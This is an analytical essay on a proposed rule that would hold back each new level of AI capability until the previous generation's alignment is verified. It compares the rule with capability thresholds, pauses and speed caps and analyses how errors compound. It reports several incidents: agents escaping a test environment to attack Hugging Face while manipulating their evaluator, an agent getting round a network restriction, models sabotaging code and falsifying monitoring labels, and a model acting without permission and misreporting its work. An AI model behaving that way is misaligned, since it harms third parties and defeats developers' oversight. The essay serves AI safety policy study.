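# Making each AI capability advance wait until the previous generation's alignment has been verified

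## The rule and the terms needed to follow it

AI companies build their most capable systems in sequence, each stronger than the last, and mostly decide for themselves when to start the next one. Under one proposed rule, a developer could not move to the next level of capability until it had adequately demonstrated that systems at the current level are aligned. An aligned system is, roughly, one that pursues what its developers and users intend and stays within its authorised limits.

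The rule addresses the risk that developers will build new AI models faster than they can check them. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a loop in which a developer hands coding and experiments to its current model, so the next, stronger model arrives sooner and takes on still more of the work. Each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build the one after, and nothing guarantees that checking will speed up at the same rate. OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it "cannot assume" progress in alignment and safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. The same post also expresses the hope that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment. The rule matters if checking falls behind; if alignment research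 does keep pace, the rule would delay developers little, because the evidence would be ready about when they wanted to move on.

People who run the leading laboratories have come close to endorsing it. The chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called for slower capability gains "so that risk prevention has time to keep up": the words are from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he has also floated checkpoints: once a model's abilities passed a set level, its developer would have to show that it had certain safety properties before taking it further or deploying it. OpenAI's chief scientist takes a similar view: Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, holds that confidence in safety has to constrain the scaling of AI systems. A contributor to the LessWrong forum thread *an ai slowdown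 is better than a pause* gives the idea its sharpest shape, a "piecewise constant function", in which capability stays flat until there is broad agreement that scientists understand the most powerful existing systems, then steps up, then stays flat again. (Understanding a system is a more demanding condition than showing that it is aligned, and the rule as stated above asks only for the second.)

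### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Developers start with pretraining, in which they run a very large network of adjustable numbers over an enormous body of text and other data, repeatedly changing the numbers slightly so that the network predicts the data better. Pachocki describes the result as "grown more than designed". Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not program the model's abilities line by line, and they can explain only parts of how it works.

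Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Developers use this to turn a text predictor into a system that reasons at length, writes software and operates a computer. Much of the alignment training also happens at this stage, with graders, usually AI systems themselves, rewarding the model for acting consistently with a written specification of good conduct. Pachocki regards this method as very effective in the average case but brittle, since it relies on training having covered the right situations and on the model generalising well from them to new ones. A second method uses the pretraining data, steering the model towards the well-behaved part of what it has absorbed. Later training can undo this. A model under heavy pressure to achieve very hard objectives can learn to adjust its aligned-seeming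 reasoning until it permits whatever achieves the goal, so a clean result early in training cannot be assumed to hold for the finished model.

Developers test models more than once, both for what they can do and for how they behave. A proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog would have researchers audit a system at several points while it is being built and, if they see warning signs, undo the later training and try again.

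Between evaluation and release, a company usually uses a new model internally, and this period can last for months. Staff often run the model as an agent, meaning a model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to the company's own count, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Such agents write code and run experiments inside the organisation that trains the next model, so a misaligned one could do harm before release. It could damage the company's systems, escape from them, or introduce flaws into the research on which its successor depends. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

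A rule that applied only at public release would take effect too late, because by then the model may have spent months helping to build the next one.

### Capability, alignment and an example of misalignment

Capability covers which tasks a system can complete, how hard they are, and how reliably it succeeds. Alignment concerns what the system uses its abilities for, and it has to hold even when the system believes nobody is watching. A model can become much more capable without becoming any more aligned.

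Pachocki divides alignment into two parts for research purposes. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to accomplish its given goal, including by following instructions in the right order of authority. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its objectives are unclear or in conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar or adversarial. He admits that the boundary is blurry, and says he mostly means value alignment when he talks about the long term.

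An attack in July 2026 shows why the division is useful. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and, with no human directing them, launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had authorised them to target the company. According to NDTV Profit's summary of Amodei's account, the agents also tried to manipulate the system that was assessing their performance, though the tangible damage was small. Pachocki adds that they kept to one limit by refraining from social engineering (tricking people into giving them access), but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what training had taught them elsewhere. They would presumably have passed a test that looked only for the manipulation of people.

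### Generations, gates and verification

A generation is a model, or a family of models, at one level of capability, which the rule treats as a single step. A gate is a decision point between generations, where development may continue only if the developer has produced specified evidence and someone has accepted it. Verification means producing and checking that evidence. It includes testing, monitoring, inspection of the model's internals, and argument based on all of these, but not mathematical proof, which nobody has for a frontier model.

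A false pass occurs when the gate lets a misaligned generation through, and a false stop occurs when it holds back a generation that was adequately aligned. A developer that demands more evidence before opening the gate will have fewer false passes but more false stops.

The rule is meant to guard against recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. An intelligence explosion is the runaway process that might follow, in which each generation builds a better one faster than the last did. The fear, as Kahn describes it, is that the systems will eventually outrun humanity's ability to control them.

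There is a case for some kind of pacing even without an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, which introduces the research agenda of the organisation Forethought, reports that technology could advance by about a century in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. That finding assumes no self-improvement loop in software, and it holds even if computing power stops growing. On this forecast, ordinary rapid progress would be enough to outpace verification.

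### How fast capability is moving

The best outside measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, although they give it free access to their models. Its researchers spent about eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and staff.

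The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. Its best guess, Rodriguez writes, was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. A simple subtraction suggests that without that help Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

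These numbers call for some caution. The benchmark index is Anthropic's own version of a public one, and it covers well-specified tasks, the kind that current training improves fastest. METR's wider range for the true speed-up was 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information and used that right on a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers largely have to trust METR on the 80%. The evidence for the doubling itself is stronger.

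Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude can do most of a task itself from only a general instruction, with a person supervising, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic did not find Claude fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. The company also acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

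OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn's article overstates this as three days of research output for each human day, but the figure measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents produced. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such metrics. These figures suggest that people are still directing the research, which AI has made much faster, and that AI is some way from building its successor alone.

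Anthropic has also published numbers on the checking, and they are more modest. In one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, an estimate the company calls conservative. An automated monitor screens every agent action before it takes effect. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human. Much of the checking therefore already depends on other AI systems. These figures are not enough to establish that verification is falling behind, because there are no earlier figures to compare them with and automated review may be good.

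### What decides the rule's worth

Whether the rule would be worth adopting depends on what evidence is enough to allow the next capability advance, how long that evidence takes to gather, and who judges it.

Showing that a model is better aligned than its predecessor does not show that it is aligned enough to build on. OpenAI describes its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which may well be true even if Astra falls short of that standard. Pachocki wants developers to build up safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But he also writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise and seems unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right about that, a strict rule could hold back the systems that researchers would need to satisfy it.

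Estimates of how long verification would take vary widely. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If each counted as a generation, verification would have had to finish within weeks to avoid delaying the next. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. However, he is referring to the alignment of superintelligent systems, and verifying a single modest advance might take much less time.

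The rule needs a certifier of alignment, the person or body that decides whether the next advance may go ahead. Anthropic and METR have already disagreed over a simpler question, whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, which is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic announced it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A certifier of alignment would have less evidence to use, since disputes about the speed of research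 can at least draw on benchmark scores.

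## How the rule differs from capability thresholds, fixed pauses and speed limits

Written out in full, the verification rule has five parameters:

> A developer may not begin activity *A* on generation *n*+1 until certifier *C* accepts evidence meeting standard *S* that generation *n* has property *P*. The capability of generation *n*+1 may exceed that of generation *n* by at most *Δ*.

*Δ* is the capability increment. Without a limit on it, a developer could verify a weak model and then train a far stronger one, even though the verification would provide very little evidence about the stronger model. OpenAI's first safety framework used a similar interval. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, it called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective compute doubled.

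*P* is alignment, which is easy to confuse with containment. A contained model may have bad aims but be unable to act on them. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes an Anthropic requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. A developer could meet that requirement with a misaligned model if the barriers around it were good enough.

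OpenAI ended its September 2026 training pause on containment grounds. An agent in training that was supposed to work offline had got round a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training of its most powerful models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access. Cutting off access limits what a misaligned model can reach, but it doesn't show whether the model would try again. Under the verification rule, that step alone would not have been enough for training to resume.

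*S* and *C* are closely linked because whoever judges the evidence usually also decides how much is enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, but somebody still has to decide what counts as "acceptably safe" in that context. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. A government or an outside evaluator could do the evaluation instead.

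*A* is the activity the rule holds back. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines development as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards to a system, and deployment as releasing it to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Deployment in this sense includes a company's own use of a model. A rule could therefore hold back training, internal use or only public release. The strict form holds back training. A weaker form would let a developer train and study generation *n*+1, but not use it for research until generation *n*'s alignment had been verified.

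### Four other rules, and where they disagree with this one

Most existing company policies use capability thresholds. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, tests each model for it, and must have certain protections in place once a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of twelve published policies, and conditions for halting development in eight (companies have since revised some of the policies). Under OpenAI's policy, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. *Coordinated Pausing* explores how developers could all pause if one of them found a sufficiently dangerous model.

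Suppose a model regularly exceeds its authority and misreports its work, but is too weak to help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. A capability threshold lets its developer continue training, while the verification rule does not. If a model is well aligned but has dangerous knowledge and poor security, the threshold stops the developer and the verification rule does not. In the bioweapons example in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer that cannot protect such a model from theft must avoid building more like it. The verification rule needs a security rule beside it because a thief could copy even a well-aligned model and retrain it.

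GPT-6 Astra is an example of capability and measured alignment rising together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that the company strengthened its protections in response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. But according to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software on which others depend) in simulation.

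A fixed pause ends on a set date, whether or not the previous generation's alignment has been verified. The best-known proposal, a 2023 open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called for at least six months without training larger models. Under the verification rule, a developer with adequate evidence of alignment after two months could proceed immediately, while one that still lacked it after six months would have to keep waiting. Fixed pauses are simple to check, but their length has to be based on a guess about how long the safety work will take.

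A cap on the rate of progress limits how much capability, or some proxy for it, may grow in a given time. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, suggested that governments might limit the growth of effective training compute, to make the transition smoother for society and reduce the risk of surprises. Suppose the cap allows fourfold growth a year and each generation is a fourfold increase. A developer that verifies its current model in three months may start the next one immediately under the verification rule, but has to wait another nine months under the cap. If the model still fails verification after a year, the cap allows the next step anyway. The cap also gives time for things that alignment evidence does not cover, such as adjustment in labour markets or better defences against misuse. Someone who cares about those might want both rules.

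A release gate keeps a model from customers but lets the developer continue training. The developer can therefore build a stronger successor on a model that failed verification, which the verification rule is meant to prevent. A release gate may also hold back a model that is aligned but too useful to attackers to release widely. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers because of concerns about such misuse. If Astra's alignment had been verified, this restriction would not have been a reason to delay its successor under the verification rule.

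### Looking back and looking forward

People often confuse two versions of the rule. The backward-looking version requires the developer to show that generation *n* is aligned, while the forward-looking version requires it to show that training generation *n*+1 will be safe. The rule as stated above is backward-looking.

Researchers can test generation *n*, watch it at work and examine its internals because it already exists. When the developer asks for permission to train generation *n*+1, there is no such model to study, so a forward-looking case has to rest on predictions about what the planned training will produce, how well the training environment can contain it, and whether staff will notice trouble in time to stop.

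A developer can pass the backward-looking version of the rule and fail the forward-looking one, or the reverse. A developer with a badly aligned model might retire it, train the successor by a different method in an isolated facility, and make a decent forward-looking case without showing that the old model was aligned. Another developer might have a well-verified model and plan to build the next with a reinforcement-learning method that nobody has tried at scale. That developer would pass the backward-looking version, but a careful reviewer might well reject its forward-looking case.

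OpenAI's recent models suggest that one generation's alignment can be a poor guide to the next's. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the scope test and GPT-6 Astra did well, so a rule that used this test to check the previous generation would have blocked the better-behaved model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. The same rule would have allowed it, because GPT-6 Astra had done well on the scope test. Two transitions measured with different tests do not establish a pattern, and 0% on one test is well short of verified alignment. But they do show that moving from "*n* is aligned" to "it is safe to build *n*+1" requires a separate argument.

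### The 2023 debate on responsible scaling

The idea of making further scaling conditional on evidence took its current form in September 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, published its account of responsible scaling policies. Such a policy states what level of capability a developer can handle with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. METR wanted each policy to specify limits, protections, evaluations, a response if a model passed the limits, and some form of accountability. It accepted that the response might be an indefinite pause if, for example, AI became capable of causing human extinction, because adequate protection might require major advances in basic science.

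*RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) described the central idea of responsible scaling policies as "evaluation-gated scaling". Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft that company's policy, distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test when it would actually try. He thought careful work could make capability evaluations reliable, and that developers could rely on them almost entirely while models were too weak to take over. For stronger models, nobody knew what safety evaluation would be enough. He wanted the policies to admit this by explicitly leaving the requirement unspecified until researchers could develop tests of whether a developer understood its model well enough to rule out deception. Developers that reached that level would have to pass those tests or stop scaling until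 research on looking inside models had advanced enough for them to pass.

Hubinger's plan starts as a capability threshold and becomes something close to the verification rule. It differs mainly in that the strict gate applies only once a model might be capable of takeover, and that the developer has to demonstrate understanding, from which alignment is supposed to follow. In a reply to critics of the post, he conceded that his sketch does not work if nobody ever works out how to do understanding-based tests, and added that any story of success at the time had to assume a solution to some unsolved problem.

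Christiano, to whom METR credits much of the intellectual content of these policies, supported them as conditional pauses. He wrote that development should pause at some point if protective measures did not improve. He thought a very good policy might cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but that this would still leave a lot of risk and that voluntary policies could not replace regulation. He valued a provision in Anthropic's first policy that required the company to define its next safety level, and how it would test for it, before scaling past the current one. He would have preferred a long, enforced global pause that also covered some computing hardware, but he thought it unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious risk.

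Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanks for help with framing the policies, came closest to the present rule. In a world that shared his views, there would be a global pause until it was clear how to go some distance further with negligible catastrophic risk, and another pause before anyone went beyond that distance. He thought the right period of pausing, or of alternating small advances with pauses, could plausibly last for decades. His condition concerns the risk of the next advance, while the present rule concerns the alignment of the previous generation, but both have the same stepwise structure.

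Critics objected mainly that responsible scaling policies let a developer continue by default. The developer stops only if tests reveal a danger it cannot handle, and it usually runs those tests itself. A commenter on Christiano's post complained that Anthropic could keep scaling as long as its own staff and trustees did not judge the risk of catastrophe too high. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, considered voluntary commitments inappropriate as well as insufficient, and proposed international oversight and a global cap on computing power for training. A commenter on Hubinger's post objected to the presumption that a pause would be temporary, since the next generation's risks might prove impossible to mitigate. This commenter argued that developers should have to show outside bodies that scaling was safe before they continued.

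The verification rule reverses the default in the same way. When evidence is missing, it makes development wait, whereas a capability threshold would let development continue. This is the rule's main appeal to people who worry about risks that tests might miss, but it also means that development can stall.

### Restraint at every level

In a 2026 essay on "capability restraint", Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes red-lighting (stopping dangerous development) from greenlighting (evaluating the next stage and approving it once it is safe enough). The most extreme proposals, which would shut down nearly all AI development indefinitely, consist almost entirely of red-lighting. Carlsmith thinks they can neglect two of the hardest tasks: allowing the alignment research that the delay is supposed to make time for, and building a body able to approve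 its results.

He also thinks it misleading to picture restraint as one long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He prefers a structure like a responsible scaling policy, in which restraint applies again at each new level and developers have a realistic way to meet the standard for the next. The verification rule also sets a condition for each advance, but he pays more attention to how developers can meet it.

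The two differ on the standard of proof. Carlsmith warns against very high absolute standards, such as formal proof or an extremely thorough consensus, because waiting has risks too. He assumes that individuals face a background risk of death of about 0.75% a year, and that the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, he calculates, further delay is worthwhile as long as each year of it lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the early years of delay to meet this condition easily, though perhaps not decades of delay.

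A gate should therefore respond to how fast the evidence is improving as well as to how much risk remains. If alignment research had stalled, Carlsmith's reasoning could favour opening a gate that the verification rule, with a fixed standard, would keep shut. He would also allow standards to change if unapproved projects were catching up. The verification rule could include such adjustments in *S*, but each one makes it easier for a developer to argue that it deserves an exception.

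### Hard cases

It makes sense to say that a new generation begins when measured capability has risen by more than *Δ* since the last verified model, rather than with each pretraining run. A developer can put an old pretrained model through a long new run of reinforcement learning, which may greatly increase what the model can do and change how it behaves. Counting only pretraining runs would miss this. METR already counted better fine-tuning methods, tools and prompting as "scaling" in 2023. Measuring from the last verified model prevents a developer from taking many small steps and never reaching a gate. Evidence of alignment applies to the model that researchers tested, so a substantial new training run calls for fresh evidence even if capability barely changes.

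The rule is harder to apply when better tools are added to an unchanged model. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI (2026) describes them as built on existing model and agent capabilities, but an agent that runs all the time may meet situations that tests of shorter tasks did not cover. Because the model is not retrained, a gate on training alone would not apply. The rule therefore has to treat the model and its tools as one system. When new tools raise the system's capability by more than *Δ*, their use has to wait, just as a training run would.

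A rule that counts generations by size or training cost fails when a smaller model is more capable. GPT-6.2 Sol is a partial example, since OpenAI sells it as the efficient model for everyday work but does not describe it as smaller. According to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra are the most capable models the company has released for cybersecurity tasks. But Sol does not meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Astra does. Whether Sol is a step up therefore depends on the ability in question, and Carlsmith warns against treating capability as a single scale. A cautious certifier would count a model as a new generation if it surpassed the previous one by more than *Δ* on any ability that could do serious harm.

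The most instructive case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. In late September, the company announced that it would not. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and communicating about its work. Training had reduced the model's "laziness", or tendency to slacken on difficult tasks, and Mint describes a trade-off between the resulting persistence and the risk of unauthorised action.

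This was a working gate on release. Rai reports Jain as saying that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests a lower bar for models it uses itself. If reports that OpenAI kept the base model for further training are right, whether the verification rule would allow that depends on the training's purpose and result. The rule permits retraining a failed model to behave better at the same level of capability, which is the ordinary way to pass after a failure, but it forbids using that model as the foundation for a more capable one.

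OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later. The system card reports that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is similar to one of the failings that had held GPT-6.1 back. It was also the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement. If GPT-6.1 counts as a generation, OpenAI appears to have moved on from one that had failed. If it counts as an unsuccessful attempt at the generation after GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 was a second attempt, and the rule would require that GPT-6 Astra had been verified and that the new model stayed within *Δ* of it. The second reading is more reasonable, because a failed candidate should not become the baseline for the next step. But it allows a developer to keep trying, and each attempt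 is another chance for a misaligned model to pass.

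## Why the previous generation's alignment should decide the next step

Models now help to make their successors, so whatever is wrong with generation *n* can be passed on to generation *n*+1. This is the main reason for the verification rule, and it is why a developer should not build on a failed candidate. Safety work takes time at every stage, and a generation can do much of that work for the next one if it is aligned, or spoil it if it is misaligned. Developers should therefore check each generation before relying on it to help produce another.

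### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from Carlsmith's premise that if developers lack the time, at each stage, to ensure that the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity, then humanity will be destroyed. He thinks automated alignment research helps a lot, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but he points out that even if AI does nearly all the work, it still matters how much time the AI has. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, give a practical reason to expect too little time. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. Capability research gets its feedback more easily, so alignment could keep improving and still fall behind.

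The second premise is that an aligned generation can help align the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), describes this as a chain before criticising it. Agent N and human researchers develop alignment methods for Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The hope is that each agent will be able to align the next, provided the gap in capability stays small. This resembles a mathematical induction, in which a property is shown to hold for a first case and then carried from each case to the next, except that here each step holds only with some probability.

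If the first agent is scheming, it could undermine the research on its successors and make every later assessment less reliable. There is some evidence that current models are capable of this kind of interference. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies of misbehaviour by frontier models from several developers, including sabotaging code and falsifying labels used in AI monitoring. Case studies cannot establish how common the behaviour is, but a developer that trained or tested a monitor on falsified labels would have a weaker check on every model it later used the monitor for.

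The conclusion is strongest for a developer that uses *n* heavily in its research. A developer that kept a suspect model out of its research altogether would close off the route for sabotage, and the alignment of *n* would then matter only as evidence about whether the developer's methods work. But a company that relies on its own models as heavily as Anthropic does would lose a lot of research help by keeping the model out.

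But an aligned model is not necessarily a good safety researcher. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is scheming. Much of alignment research consists of judgements that people make unreliably and cannot easily check, such as how well a laboratory test predicts behaviour in the world. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI agents may also make kinds of mistakes that reviewers don't look for, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could see the name.

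Bowkis and colleagues therefore add a condition that the verification rule also needs. If Agent N+1 will do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether people can judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. A certifier who checked only whether *n* has good intentions would miss this.

### Whether alignment carries over

Evidence that *n* is aligned is a good guide to *n*+1 only if the methods that worked on one model also work on a more capable one in less familiar situations. Pachocki calls generalization the "fundamental challenge of AI alignment." As models become smarter, they work with higher-level concepts and in environments increasingly unlike those of their training. The values they learned may not extend to new situations, and their developers may be unable to predict their behavior. A model trained today must also deal with a growing variety of other AIs.

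Pachocki concludes that the ability to test alignment techniques is arguably even more important now than the techniques themselves. That supports making each capability advance wait for verification, but verification is getting harder because monitoring a model's written reasoning, the method OpenAI has relied on most, is becoming less dependable. Pachocki doubts that any laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

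Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make a more radical objection. Their *A Closer Look at Before and After* divides AI development into the period before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and the period after, when it could do so if it preferred to. Developers have to do their alignment work in the first period, and it has to hold in the second, which they cannot safely use for testing. The first real test of whether an AI would take over therefore comes only when a system is able to.

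They compare this to choosing a dictator for a country by first making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well while the townspeople are watching and can still remove him, but that is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. A developer could try tricking a weak model into believing it has a chance to seize power, but a model weak enough to fall for the trick differs from one that finds a real opportunity and understands it in detail. If AIs build their own successors, the successors' internal workings will probably differ too, so applying what researchers learned from the old models requires an untested theory of how such minds change.

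A long record of passed gates would not convince Yudkowsky and Soares that the next step is safe. Newtonian mechanics had an enormous record of correct predictions, and only small anomalies, such as an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, suggested that it would fail at speeds close to that of light. They imagine a regulator who has to forbid an interstellar delivery on which Earth's survival depends because nobody can explain that shift. They doubt that a real regulator would do this, and they want the world to back off from the project entirely.

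I think the objection succeeds against one use of the rule, treating nine good generations as proof that the tenth will be safe. It does not show that alignment will fail to carry over.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right on the first attempt when they have robust tools and a theory that predicts well. The dispute is over how close AI developers are to having both. Pachocki admits that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which is evidence for the pessimistic view.

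### Small steps and repeated checks

The main reply is that no one has to align a vastly smarter system in a single step. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum essay written in response to the book, proposes that each generation align a successor only slightly more capable than itself. Oversight would become harder as models improved, but the models doing the overseeing would improve as well.

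In the essay's example, developers first train agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. They then ask these agents to build a system that the developers can trust with 24-month tasks. For this to work, building the 24-month system must itself be a 12-month task. Many of the weaker agents could work together to grade one stronger agent, or they could test it on hard forecasting questions from the past whose answers they have but it does not. The second method needs known answers, which are scarce in the parts of alignment research that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

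Small steps would keep each extrapolation short, but the plan has several other requirements. One is that the first generation is actually aligned, because the chain starts with it. The essay concedes that agents might already be scheming by the time they can do hard research. Its author thinks this could go either way, while a commenter pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Automatic checks can catch a model that alters the tests in such tasks, but it is much less clear what would catch a model that proposed a change making its successor better at avoiding oversight.

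Failures also have to become visible while they are still survivable. A scheming model that acts only when it expects to win could behave well through many small increases in capability and then misbehave after one more, so a small step in capability would greatly increase the danger. But hiding perfectly is difficult, and models would probably fail at it in ways that people noticed before they mastered it, which favours the gradual plan. The attack on Hugging Face was a visible failure of this kind. Developers would still have to remove the cause of such failures, because training a model until the bad behaviour disappears from tests might only teach it when to hide.

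The verification rule makes these conditions easier to meet because it requires evidence about each helper before it helps, and the limit *Δ* keeps the steps short. But the rule cannot provide a safe test of the first system able to take over. At that point the certifier needs some understanding of why the earlier successes should continue, and if nobody has it, a strict certifier would not approve the next step.

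### How errors compound

Even if each generation is very likely to be aligned, the chance that all of them are falls quickly as the chain grows. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of being aligned, given that all its predecessors were. The chance that ten in a row are aligned is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If the chance for each generation is 75%, the chance that three in a row are aligned is only about 42%. A developer that wanted a 90% chance over ten generations would need about 99% at each.

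Multiplying is exact if the 95% is each generation's chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded. If it is each generation's chance considered separately, multiplying assumes independence, meaning that one generation's success or failure doesn't change the probability that the next succeeds. This is doubtful because successive models share training methods, data and staff, and a misaligned model may help to misalign its successor.

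This kind of correlation raises the chance that the whole chain succeeds, if each generation's chance of success stays the same. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company's alignment method is sound and always works, and a 10% chance that it is flawed and works half the time. Each generation taken separately still has a 95% chance of success, but the chance of ten successes is now about 90%, because the failures are concentrated in the cases where the method is flawed.

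The figures so far assume that every misaligned generation breaks the chain, but a gate is meant to catch some of them. Suppose it catches 80% of misaligned models and never stops an aligned one, and that after a model is stopped, the developer can try again with the same chance of success. Out of 100 candidates, 95 are aligned and pass, four are misaligned and stopped, and one is misaligned and passes. About 99% of the models that pass are therefore aligned, and the chance of ten aligned generations in a row rises to about 90%.

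| Assumption | Ten generations at 95% each | Three generations at 75% each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, no gate | 60% | 42% |
| Perfectly correlated, no gate | 95% | 75% |
| Failures never coincide, no gate | 50% | 25% |
| Independent, gate catches 80% of failures | 90% | 82% |

The last row is a good argument for the rule, but it depends on the gate detecting failures. If the tests can't detect the kind of misalignment that occurs, the chance goes back to 60%. Trying again also makes the outcome worse than the table shows if each attempt teaches the developer how to pass the tests without fixing the problem.

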